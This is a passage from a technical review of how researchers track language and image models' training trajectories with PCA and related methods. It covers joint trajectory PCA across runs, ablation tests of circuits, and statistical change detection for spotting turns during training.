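where each product is an inner product, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and the later checkpoint. The second part comes from the unembedding matrix alone. When they gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 of its training, it preferred "is" to "are". When they used the unembedding matrix from the end of training with the same internal state, the preference reversed. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier trained on the internal states could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost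 perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A turn early in training may therefore mark when a model starts to express information that it already has.

A researcher could check for this by applying one unembedding matrix to the internal states of every checkpoint and repeating the PCA. If the turn disappears, the changing matrix was probably responsible. But the result may depend on how well the matrix and the states line up. Using the final matrix raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on verb agreement at step 1,000 from 0.800 to 0.925. When He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to match the checkpoint's own matrix as closely as possible, accuracy was only 0.566.

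### From a turn to a mechanism

The outputs that changed most are the best place to start. In the two-skill example, the loadings of the second component mix $A$ and $B$, but the change in the outputs from time 0 to time 1 is exactly $A$, and the change from time 1 to time 2 is exactly $B$. Comparing the changes before and after a turn is therefore useful alongside reading the loadings.

The next step is to look for the same pattern in fresh texts. With 10,000 outputs and many possible descriptions, some description will fit the extreme values by chance. The researcher doesn't have to repeat the PCA for this. If $X_{\text{new}}$ contains the centred outputs of the same checkpoints on the new texts, then

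$$X_{\text{new}}^{\top} u_i / \lambda_i$$

gives the loadings of the new outputs, by the same formula as for the original ones. The researcher should fix the threshold and the baseline before looking at these values.

A researcher can use a pattern in the outputs to form a hypothesis about a circuit, then measure that circuit directly at each checkpoint. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times, and measured how much each head attended from a token to the one that had followed it in earlier repeats. Random tokens are useful because a model cannot predict them from memorised phrases. If some runs reach the turn earlier than others, the circuit's score should also change earlier in those runs.

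Some circuits have no ready-made test. Wang and colleagues calculated the local learning coefficient of one attention head at a time by perturbing only that head's parameters. When they grouped the heads by how the coefficient changed over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage to the model's predictions of repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. In-context learning also developed at different times in the two heads, so a turn labelled "induction" may combine at least two changes.

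Timing alone doesn't show that a circuit caused a turn. A stronger test is to remove the circuit's contribution while the model runs (ablation) and project the resulting outputs onto the original components. In the two-skill example, removing skill $B$ from the finished model moves the model from the end of the path back to the turn. The model's first score falls from 0.71 to 0, and its second rises from −0.35 to 0.35.

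Olsson and colleagues ran a similar test in their small models. They took the change in the 10,000 losses over the window and scaled it to unit length, giving a vector $d$. For each head, they calculated the inner product $\langle a, d\rangle$, where $a$ is the change in the losses when they removed that head. Induction heads had negative values, which means that removing them partly undoes the change over the window. In one six-layer model, another head had a similar effect even though it was not an induction head and developed only in the second half of training. They could not explain this.

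The method of ablation affects the result. Olsson and colleagues report ablations in which they removed a head's output but kept the attention patterns of all later heads fixed. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads through these patterns, so induction can continue under this method even when the previous-token head is missing. To test this dependence, the researcher has to let the later patterns change as well.

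Removing any important part of a model makes its outputs worse, so the test also needs a comparison with similar parts. In one experiment, He and colleagues took internal states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training and rebuilt the final unembedding matrix from a set of learned directions. Removing eight of these directions reduced accuracy on verb agreement from 0.900 to 0.487, and keeping only those eight gave 0.938. Removing eight random directions with similar properties gave 0.931, so the original eight mattered in particular. A test of a turn could use the same design but measure position along a component instead of accuracy.

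Ablation tests a circuit that already exists. To find out whether the turn depends on the model's ability to build that circuit, the researcher has to retrain the model without that ability, as with the one-layer transformers, or without the data that make the circuit useful. For induction, removing the data could mean training on texts with few repeated phrases. Olsson and colleagues saw the same transition in some small models trained only on books, but books contain plenty of repetition, so this doesn't test whether repetition is necessary. If the model's whole path changes after retraining, the intervention was too broad to reveal much about one turn. If the turn remains, the researcher should check whether another circuit is doing the same job.

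An intervention can also change the timing of a mechanism without removing it. He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the typical direction in this matrix was strongest, from 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. If a turn in the outputs moved the same way, the unembedding matrix would be at least partly responsible for it. They ran each setting only once. The matrix also held about 42 per cent of these models' parameters, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B, so the effect could be smaller in larger models.

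### Features followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 track features instead of principal components. They use a crosscoder, a small network that rebuilds the internal states of several checkpoints from a shared list of features, using only a few at a time. Unlike principal components, the features don't have to be perpendicular. Because the checkpoints share one list, a researcher can see when a feature appears, changes or fades.

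In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens. Features that responded to single tokens were replaced by features for broader groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. This continued after the model's accuracy on the test tasks had levelled off, so a path made only from its answers to those tasks could miss the change. Two or three checkpoints are too few to date a change, so these results can't show whether the features changed at a turn.

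*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) found, from a series of checkpoints, that most features began to form around the same point in training and that more complex ones appeared later. It relates this to an earlier account in which a transformer first learns the statistics of its data and then features. If most features begin to form together, this could plausibly produce a turn in the outputs, but the turn might come later if the model needs time to use the features.

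He and colleagues, who applied the same idea to the unembedding matrix, give the most precise dates. In the Pythia models, they found a window from step 512 to step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. They note that this is close to the transition that Olsson and colleagues placed at roughly 1 to 2 per cent in large models. The agreement looks closer when measured in tokens. Pythia trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so its window runs from about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, while the transition in Olsson and colleagues' small models took place between about 1 and 3 billion.

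This is still only a rough match between different models. Much else happens in the same period, including the end of Pythia's learning-rate warm-up at step 1,430. However, halving the warm-up in one of the 31-million-parameter models didn't change when the typical direction was strongest. A direct test would be to run PCA on the outputs of the same Pythia checkpoints and check whether a turn falls inside the window. Repeating this in models with faster and slower unembedding matrices would show whether the turn and the window move together.

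Features also depend on the choice of checkpoints, as principal components do. He and colleagues classified 24 per cent of the features in Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 per cent. The date of the reorganisation was much more stable. Of the 21 sets of features they fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave the same window and the other gave an adjacent window.

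## Projecting several runs and known solutions together

Running PCA on each training run separately gives each run its own axes, so the plots are hard to compare. Joint trajectory PCA puts the checkpoints of several runs into one table and computes one set of components for all of them. Olsson and colleagues did this for their small models in 2022. With shared axes, a researcher can also plot known solutions to the task and see which ones a model approaches during training.

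### Two ideal solutions to a regression task

The 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues is the most detailed example. Their transformers did the kind of regression described earlier, with 16 pairs $(x, y)$ in each sequence. Each $x$ was a list of eight random numbers, and each $y$ was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. The eight weights, which stay the same throughout a sequence, are called a task.

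Carroll and colleagues trained 24 models that differed in the number of tasks, $M$, in their training data. It ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one model had an unlimited supply. The best strategy depends on $M$. If there are only a few tasks, a model can memorise them and work out which one it is looking at. Its best estimate of the weights is then an average of the memorised tasks $t_m$, in which tasks that fit the pairs so far count for more:

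$$\hat t = \frac{\sum_m c_m t_m}{\sum_m c_m}, \qquad c_m = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^{\top}x_j)^2\Big).$$

If every sequence has a new task, memorising is useless and the best method is ridge regression, which fits the weights to the pairs while pulling them towards zero:

$$\hat t = (Z^{\top}Z + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}Z^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the inputs so far and $y$ lists their answers.

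A made-up example with one weight instead of eight shows how the memorising solution differs from ridge regression. Suppose a model has memorised two tasks, with weights 1 and −1, and sees the pair $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$. The coefficients $c_m$ are $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-9}$, so the memorising solution assigns almost all the probability to the first task and estimates the weight at 0.999. Ridge regression estimates it at $0.5/1.125 = 0.44$.

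### Building the joint table

To compare the models fairly, Carroll and colleagues included the same task in every training set and evaluated all the models on 512 new sequences from that task. With 2,203 checkpoints per run, the table has 52,872 rows and 8,192 columns. Because the table has more rows than columns, the covariance matrix is smaller than the matrix with one entry for every pair of checkpoints. With a single run, the covariance matrix is the larger of the two.

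The two ideal solutions are not rows in this table. Instead, the researcher calculates their predictions on the same 512 sequences, writes them as a row $g$ in the same order, and projects them afterwards:

$$(g - \bar x)\,V_2,$$

where $\bar x$ holds the column averages of the table and $V_2$ the loadings of the first two components. The solutions therefore have no influence on the axes. Ridge regression gives one point, and the memorising solution gives a different point for each $M$.

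A projection can shrink the distance between two points but can't increase it. If a path stays far from a solution in the plot, the model is far from that solution, but a path that reaches the solution in the plot may still be far from it in the dimensions the plot omits. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured the distances in the full output space.

Joint PCA also changes what the components describe. If all runs have the same number of checkpoints, the joint covariance is the average covariance within the runs plus the covariance of the runs' average positions. A component can therefore have a large variance because the runs' average positions differ, even if no run changed direction.

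Suppose one run learns skill $A$ and then $B$, as in the earlier two-skill example, and another learns $B$ and then $A$. Each run on its own has 80 per cent of its variance along $A+B$ and 20 per cent along $A-B$. The joint covariance is

$$\frac{1}{48}\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix} + \frac{3}{48}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{48}\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every direction now has the same variance, so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes. If it returns $A$ and $B$ themselves, neither score has a peak or trough at the switch. Each score either rises and then levels off or stays level and then rises, and only the plot of one score against the other has a corner. Subtracting each run's own average before the PCA removes the second matrix and restores the split of 80 and 20.

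### Models that approach ridge regression and then leave

The first two components explained 27.5 per cent of the variance in the joint table. This is much less than in the single runs discussed earlier, but joint PCA describes many paths at once. The first two components of 24 independent random walks from the same starting point would explain only about 7 per cent. The models' paths therefore have much in common, as expected when models learn versions of the same task.

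The first component closely followed each model's loss on the 512 sequences. The second followed the difference between ridge regression and the memorising solutions. Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended near their memorising solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression. The models trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two, and their losses were still falling slowly.

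The models trained on the fewest tasks went straight to the memorising solution. With more tasks, the path bent further towards ridge regression before turning back to memorising. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge". They dated when a model turned away from ridge regression by its loss on sequences with entirely new tasks, which is lowest when the model is most like ridge regression.

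| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | End of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 46 | 3,300 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |

The dates get later as the number of tasks rises, with a large jump between 46 and 64 tasks. All the runs had the same learning-rate schedule and checkpoint steps, so neither can explain why the dates differ. But a date alone doesn't prove that a model left ridge regression, because every loss curve has a lowest point. The model with 512 tasks reached its lowest loss on new tasks at step 34,400 but ended near ridge regression.

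### How far to trust the turn

Carroll and colleagues knew that a random walk also produces turns, and say they treated this one as meaningful only because it agreed with the loss on new tasks. In each run that showed the effect, the second score turned when that loss reached its minimum. The match is good supporting evidence because the PCA used only sequences from a familiar task and none of the models' predictions on new tasks.

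The agreement depended on prior knowledge. The PCA found the difference between the two solutions without any information about either, but the researchers already knew that loss on new tasks would distinguish them. They had also varied the number of tasks, which determines where a model ends up, so many of the runs differed along this direction. Runs that differed only in their random seeds would vary much less along it, and a joint PCA of them might not find the same component.

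The spacing of the checkpoints affected the curves more than the number of sequences did. Carroll and colleagues got much the same picture from the logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone as from the combined set, but not from the evenly spaced checkpoints alone. One likely reason is that the models with 16 to 46 tasks all turned by step 3,300, and only about 2 per cent of the evenly spaced checkpoints fall in that period, compared with about 19 per cent of the combined set.

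Plotting more components made the turn clearer for the model with 128 tasks, which turned sharply in the plot of the second score against the fourth. The fourth component depended mostly on late positions in the sequence, and the third mostly on the first two positions.

The analysis gave similar curves for three smaller transformer designs, the smallest with one attention head per layer instead of four. The number of tasks needed for a model to stay at ridge regression rose slightly with model size. But the main runs all started from the same initial parameters, so they can't show how much the timing of the stages varies with the random seed.

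### A tradeoff between loss and complexity

Why would a model approach a solution that it later abandons? Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after $n$ examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $L$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ its complexity, estimated with the local learning coefficient. The first term grows faster with the number of examples than the second, so a simple solution can be preferable early and a more accurate one later. If memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a complexity 20 higher, it becomes preferable after about 20,000 examples. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, it takes about 250,000.

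With more training tasks, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, which would explain why the models leave ridge regression later. The measurements broadly agreed with this explanation. The complexity of the fully trained memorising models rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression around the point where the transient effect began, but it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks.

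The theory also predicts that every model trained on a finite number of tasks will eventually leave ridge regression, but those trained on 362 or more did not. These models may have been too small to memorise so many tasks, or their training may have been too short. Training also may not follow the Bayesian rule closely enough, since the formula describes statistical inference rather than gradient descent.

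### Distances between probability distributions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues compared far more runs in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024). They trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, and saved about 70 checkpoints of each, 151,407 in total. The configurations combined six networks, from 0.3 to 44 million parameters, with different optimisation algorithms, batch sizes, forms of regularisation and seeds.

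For each image, a classifier gives a probability to each of the ten categories. Mao and colleagues measured how far apart two classifiers were with the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$d(p, q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)},$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $c$ runs over the categories. They marked two reference points. "Ignorance" gives every category a probability of one tenth, and "truth" gives the correct category a probability of 1. A classifier's distance from truth is exactly half its loss.

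This distance is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities than a straight-line distance is. If a classifier's probability for the right answer on an image rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its distance from truth on that image falls from 3.5 to 2.3.

To draw the paths, they used intensive principal component analysis (InPCA). The procedure resembles the calculation with the smaller matrix earlier. It starts from the table $D$ of distances between all pairs of checkpoints, centres the rows and columns, multiplies by $-\tfrac12$, and finds the eigenvectors. With squared straight-line distances, this is ordinary PCA and no eigenvalue can be negative. With Bhattacharyya distances, some can be. A separation along an axis with a negative eigenvalue is subtracted from the squared length instead of added to it, so two checkpoints that are 3 units apart along a positive axis and 3 along a negative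 one are at distance zero:

$$3^2 - 3^2 = 0.$$

The second axis for CIFAR-10 was negative, so points that look far apart in the plot can be nearly identical classifiers, and the angles and circles used earlier to measure turns lose their ordinary meaning. Comparing the original distances is a safer way to find a turn than looking at the shape of the plot.

The first three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the "stress", which measures how well the plot preserves the table of distances. Stress is calculated from the squares of the eigenvalues, which gives more weight to the largest ones, so this figure is not comparable to explained variance. A single random walk would have 92 per cent of its stress in three dimensions, but 83 per cent of its variance. For 2,296 independent random walks from a common start, three dimensions would capture less than 0.1 per cent of the stress, so the classifiers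 do follow similar paths. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 checkpoints and 1,000 categories, three dimensions captured about 84 per cent.

Mao and colleagues also tried ordinary PCA on the probabilities. Three components explained 91 per cent of the variance on the training images, but the picture exaggerated the differences between network designs. It also hid the small differences between classifiers late in training, and it hid a group of classifiers that had strayed from the common path.

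### Reading the three dimensions

One of the three dimensions can be interpreted as the line from ignorance to truth, and the other two as the directions in which the path leaves ignorance and arrives at truth. Mao and colleagues tested this by building the axes from only four points: ignorance, truth, an average of classifiers about 20 per cent of the way along, and another of classifiers about 80 per cent of the way along. After they left out the classifiers that had strayed furthest, these axes preserved the distances between the rest about as well as axes computed from all the data.

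They suggest that the path bends because networks learn the same easy images early and the same hard images late. None of their networks followed the shortest path from ignorance to truth, which a network would take if it improved on all images at the same rate.

To compare networks that learn at different speeds, they measured progress by the position of the nearest point on that shortest path instead of by training steps. At equal progress, networks that differed only in their seeds were typically about 0.05 from their average, compared with about 0.15 between two different configurations and 1.15 between ignorance and truth. The network's design affected the path most, followed by the optimisation algorithm. A large residual network, a common type of image classifier, followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of steps.

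Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on random labels, then switched to the correct ones. Despite this unusual starting point, most of these networks were close to the usual path within about three passes through the correctly labeled data.

### What a shared path means for stages

If many runs follow the same path, a turn probably depends more on the data and the task than on chance differences between runs. But a shared path also weakens the earlier test, which checks whether a turn and an independent sign of a stage move together between runs. When one network learns faster than another, everything on its path happens earlier, including unrelated events. The researcher should therefore check whether the turn and the sign also move together when measured by progress instead of steps. Runs that take different paths, like those with different numbers of tasks, provide a stronger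 test.

A shared path with few dimensions doesn't imply that learning happens in stages. A gradual shift from easy images to hard ones would bend the path without any boundary between stages. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that linear models, which can only take weighted sums of their inputs, trace paths similar to those of deep networks. This is a stronger reason for caution, because linear models have no layers of interacting parts in which a new mechanism could form.

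A linear model's error along each pattern in its inputs shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, and the fraction is larger for patterns that account for more of the variation in the inputs. In images, text and sound, a few patterns account for most of the variation, so the model learns these quickly and the rest slowly. Mao and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that this imbalance keeps the paths low-dimensional. The number of dimensions also depends on the size of the initial weights relative to the correct ones, and on how long training lasts.

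Such a model can produce a turn. Suppose it learns two patterns from the start, one ten times as fast as the other, so that its progress is

$$a = 1 - e^{-t}, \qquad b = 1 - e^{-t/10}.$$

The difference $a - b$ rises until $t = 2.56$ and then falls. At that point the model has learned 92 per cent of the first pattern and 23 per cent of the second, and nothing has switched on or off. A useful control would be to train a linear model on the same data and include its checkpoints in the joint analysis. If its trajectory turns at the same amount of progress as the network's, the researcher doesn't need a new mechanism to explain the turn.

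### Later work across seeds, sizes and designs

Joint trajectory PCA can also use measurements other than outputs. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied it to the 16 attention heads of a small language model, measuring how each head responded to slight shifts in the data towards a particular kind of text, such as computer code or legal documents. Each kind of text gave one path through training, with one coordinate per head. Three components explained 98 per cent of the variance, although a high figure is easier to reach with only 16 coordinates. The second component separated the induction heads from heads that handle common groups of tokens. The paper adds that PCA alone probably won't be enough for larger models, which learn more complex patterns.

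For larger language models, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* placed Pythia runs of five sizes, including seven seeds of one size, in a common space of log-probabilities. It plotted them with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances. Some paths appeared to jump in two dimensions but looked more continuous in three, so a bend in a t-SNE plot is poor evidence that the path turned in the original space.

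The measurements behind the plot are more useful than the plot itself. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, doubling the time between two checkpoints increased their squared distance in this space by only about 10 to 25 per cent, whereas in a random walk it would double. The models' outputs were mostly fluctuating within a small region at this late stage, so an unconfined random walk is a poor comparison.

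*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes another low-dimensional description of training, and cites the paths shared by different networks as a reason to expect such a description to work. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have followed Carroll and colleagues in applying joint trajectory PCA to the outputs of language models with different seeds or designs.

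The training runs and known solutions needed for such a projection exist. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram predictors, which predict a word from the $n-1$ words before it by counting how often each combination occurs in the training data. The models included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, agreement with the simplest predictor peaked first, followed by agreement with predictors that use more context. As the models moved towards one predictor, they moved away from the simpler ones, much as the regression models approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

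Michaelov and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which ignores differences in scale, so a peak doesn't show that a model's probabilities were close to the predictor's. Projecting the n-gram predictors into a joint PCA of the models' log-probabilities, and measuring the distances between predictors and models in the full space, would test whether they were close. The outputs must mean the same thing in every model, which Michaelov and colleagues ensured by choosing words that are a single token for all of them.

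## Detecting a turn while training is still running

It is easier to recognise a turn in the record of a finished run than to notice one soon after it happens, and predicting one is harder still. Published studies of output trajectories, including those by Hoogland and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues, have identified turns only afterwards, by running PCA on the checkpoints of completed runs. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied the method to a model's outputs during training and measured how quickly or reliably it revealed a turn. Our knowledge of live use therefore comes from calculation and from tests of other signals.

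Detection and early warning need separate scores, because a monitor can be excellent at one and poor at the other. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes meant to warn that a language model is about to get stuck repeating itself. On Mistral, the probes detected 99 per cent of the failures but gave early warning of fewer than half. The median first alarm came after the repetition had started.

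### How the components change during a run

In the two-skill example, the model learns $A$ from time 0 to 1 and $B$ from time 1 to 2. Suppose a researcher runs PCA when the model has learned a share $\beta$ of $B$. The record then covers a time $T = 1+\beta$, and the variances and covariance are

$$\mathrm{var}(a) = \frac{\tfrac13+\beta}{T} - \frac{(\tfrac12+\beta)^2}{T^2}, \qquad \mathrm{var}(b) = \frac{\beta^3}{3T} - \frac{\beta^4}{4T^2}, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(a,b) = \frac{\beta^2}{4T^2}.$$

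| Share of $B$ learned | Variance along PC2 | Angle between PC1 and $A$ | Distance from the line traced during $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 1.2° | 10% of $A$'s length |
| 50% | 9.8% | 15.8° | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 45° | 100% |

When the model has learned a tenth of $B$, it has already moved away from its old line by a tenth of that line's length, but the second component still looks negligible. This is partly because explained variance averages the squared distances over the whole record, and the model was learning $B$ for only a small part of it.

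The components also rotate as checkpoints arrive. The first component starts along $A$ and ends halfway between $A$ and $B$, so each new PCA changes the scores of all the old checkpoints. The signs can flip from one PCA to the next as well. *Incremental Principal Component Analysis Exact implementation and continuity corrections* (2019) describes corrections that keep the components continuous over time. Comparing each component with its previous version fixes the signs, but two components with similar variances can still swap places or mix.

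A random walk causes a different problem because its second score turns in the middle of the record. A researcher who repeats the PCA during a run will therefore always find a turn, but never a recent one. To check for this, the researcher can watch whether the turn moves as the record grows, instead of cutting the record short as in the earlier test. For a walk with equal steps, the date of the turn advances by one step for every two steps of training, while in the two-skill example it stays at time 1. If noise makes the date uncertain by 50 steps either way, the record has to grow by about 200 steps before the walk's turn has clearly moved.

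### Smoothing and curvature at the end of the record

A Gaussian kernel averages each checkpoint with those before and after it, but the newest checkpoint has none after it. Hoogland and colleagues' widest kernel for their language model had a standard deviation of 160. Waiting for two standard deviations of later data would take 320 training steps if the 160 is measured in steps, or 3,200 if it is measured in saved checkpoints.

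Averaging only past checkpoints avoids the wait but introduces a lag. If a score rises and then falls at the same speed, the average of the last $m$ checkpoints peaks $m/2$ checkpoints late. The researcher then has to wait until the average has fallen by more than the noise.

Estimating the slope directly doesn't avoid this problem. When a researcher fits a parabola to a window of checkpoints, the slope estimate is four times as noisy at the end of the window as in the middle. Evolutes and forms depend on second and third derivatives, which are even noisier, so they are poorly suited to detecting turns during training.

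### Frozen axes and the part they miss

A better approach is to stop updating the axes. The researcher computes them from the checkpoints available so far, keeps them fixed, and projects each new checkpoint onto them. If $\bar x$ is the average of the old checkpoints and the columns of $V$ are the frozen components, a new output vector $x$ splits into scores $V^{\top}(x-\bar x)$ and a residual

$$e = (x-\bar x) - VV^{\top}(x-\bar x).$$

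The residual is the part of the output that the frozen axes do not capture. In the two-skill example, with the axis frozen at time 1, its length is exactly the share of $B$ learned. A sudden growth in the residual can therefore signal a turn.

Continuously updating the components weakens this alarm, because the axes shift toward the model's new outputs. When the model has learned half of $B$, the latest checkpoint is 0.50 from the frozen line but only 0.31 from the updated first component. By the end, these distances are 1 and 0.35. With two updated components, the distance from the plane they span is zero throughout.

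The noise determines how early the alarm works. Suppose the outputs typically fluctuate around the path by 0.3 times $A$'s length. Before the switch, the squared residual averages 0.09. With a tenth of $B$ learned, it averages 0.10, which is 11 per cent higher. If the noise is spread evenly over 10,000 independent directions, the squared residual varies by only about 1.4 per cent from one checkpoint to the next, so the increase is about eight standard deviations and easy to detect. If the noise is confined to 10 directions, the squared residual varies by about 45 per cent, and the same increase is too small to detect. Real outputs are correlated, so the effective number of directions is smaller than the number of outputs, and the researcher has to measure the variation rather than assume it.

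The researcher should set the normal level of the residual on checkpoints that come after those used to compute the axes, before switching the alarm on. PCA fits some of the noise in the checkpoints used to compute the axes, which makes their residuals too small. If the normal level were based on them, the next few checkpoints would set off the alarm even if nothing had changed.

Knowing the direction of $B$ in advance would make the turn much easier to detect. In the example with 10,000 noise directions, the score along $A-B$ falls by 0.07 while the model learns the first tenth of $B$. The noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.003, so the fall is more than 20 standard deviations instead of eight. The direction could come from an earlier run, a smaller model or a known solution. For example, a researcher could use the difference between ridge regression and a memorising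 solution as a fixed axis and watch a new run move along it.

It is unclear how well axes carry over between models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* ran one PCA on Pythia models of every size. The top components followed similar curves in all of them, but the lower components looked more like noise. Axes from a small model may therefore capture a large model's main drift but miss its smaller turns.

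The timing of a turn carries over between runs even less well. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each. Some capabilities appeared suddenly as the models learned the attention patterns that the tasks required, at times that varied randomly between seeds. A previous run can suggest where to look in function space, but its timing could be badly wrong for a new run.

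### What sets off a residual alarm

A residual alarm responds to movement in a new direction, which can happen without a new stage. A random walk sets it off every time because each step goes in a new direction. The residual's growth rate helps somewhat to distinguish a random walk from a new stage. In the two-skill example, the residual doubles when the time since the switch doubles, while a random walk's residual grows only by a factor of 1.4 when the time since the axes were frozen doubles. But a model that curves gradually, without a stage boundary, also produces a steadily growing residual.

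The alarm also misses any turn that stays within the frozen axes. If a model starts to lose skill $A$, it moves back along its old line and the residual stays at zero, so the researcher also needs to watch the scores for reversals. For example, the regression models that approached ridge regression and then left it would show their change of course in the scores if the axes already included the difference between the two solutions.

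### Delay and false alarms

An alarm needs a threshold, and lowering it speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely. Statisticians call the study of this trade-off sequential change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, illustrates it with a simulated series that changes at observation 500. An alarm with a threshold of 2 went off 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have made detection quicker, but it caused a false alarm at observation 112.

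Their example uses a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each new observation $x_n$, it calculates $\ell(x_n)$, the logarithm of how much more probable that value would be after the change than before it. It then updates a running total:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\bigr).$$

Before the change, $\ell$ is negative on average, so the total stays near zero. Afterwards, $\ell$ is positive on average, and the total rises until it reaches the threshold. The total can therefore accumulate small pieces of evidence across checkpoints, unlike an alarm that uses only one checkpoint at a time.

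For independent observations, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly $\ln R / D$ when false alarms are rare. Here $R$ is the average number of observations before a false alarm, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the distributions before and after the change are. If the change shifts a bell curve by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. The delays, in checkpoints, are then:

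| Average checkpoints before a false alarm | Shift of 0.5 s.d. | Shift of 1 s.d. | Shift of 2 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 18 | 4.6 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold increases the delay by only a third, so it makes sense to be strict. With an average of 1,000 checkpoints before a false alarm, a run of 500 checkpoints has a 39 per cent chance of at least one. With an average of 10,000, the chance is 5 per cent.

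These delays are too short for training, where a fluctuation often lasts for several checkpoints. If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, the delay is nine times as long, so a delay of 18 checkpoints becomes about 166. At one checkpoint every 100 steps, that is 16,600 steps, nearly twice the length of the stage in which Hoogland and colleagues' language model formed its induction heads. Saving checkpoints more often has limited benefit, because closer checkpoints are also more correlated. However, the table is for a shift of constant size, and a residual that keeps growing as the model learns will cross the threshold sooner.

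Basic CUSUM also requires the researcher to know what the data will look like after the change. *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection* (Xie, Xie and Moustakides, 2018) develops a version for signals that switch to an unknown direction. The method first removes the known direction, as the residual does, and then estimates the new one from a sliding window of later observations, which adds a delay of one window. Removing the old direction also discards part of the signal. If the new direction makes an angle $\phi$ with the old one, a fraction $\sin^2\phi$ of the signal's power remains, or a quarter at 30 degrees.

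The window can be impractically long. The paper's simple rule for tuning the method requires more than

$$\frac{(k-1)(1+\rho)}{\rho^2}$$

observations, where $k$ is the number of outputs and $\rho$ is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in one output. With 8,192 outputs, this is about 83 checkpoints if $\rho$ is 100, and more than 16,000 if $\rho$ is 1. The researcher can tune the method by simulation when the window is shorter, but a weak signal will still give a poor estimate of the new direction. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) extends the method to several new directions at once, which seems closer to what happens when a model is learning many things.

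This theory assumes that the data behave consistently until the change. A model in training drifts, slows down and responds to its learning-rate schedule, so a false-alarm rate calculated from a formula isn't reliable on its own. The researcher has to measure the rate on runs without the relevant change.

### The cost of each checkpoint

The largest part of the computation is running the model on the inputs. The 10,000 texts that Hoogland and colleagues used contain as many tokens as 100 steps of their language model's training. Running a model on a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so live monitoring every 100 steps would add about a third to the computation the training run needs.

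The same measurement takes a smaller share of the compute in larger runs. A Pythia model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so processing the same texts takes as much compute as 1.6 steps, and monitoring every 100 steps adds less than 2 per cent. Recording ten well-separated positions from each of 1,000 texts would cut this tenfold, but the inputs would be less varied.

The PCA takes very little compute compared with running the model. With frozen axes, computing a checkpoint's three scores from its 10,000 outputs takes 30,000 multiplications. Even an exact update of the full analysis is practical, since a new checkpoint only adds one row and one column to the matrix $XX^{\top}$. With 5,000 checkpoints, computing that row and column takes about 50 million multiplications, while running a model with 3 million parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 30 trillion.

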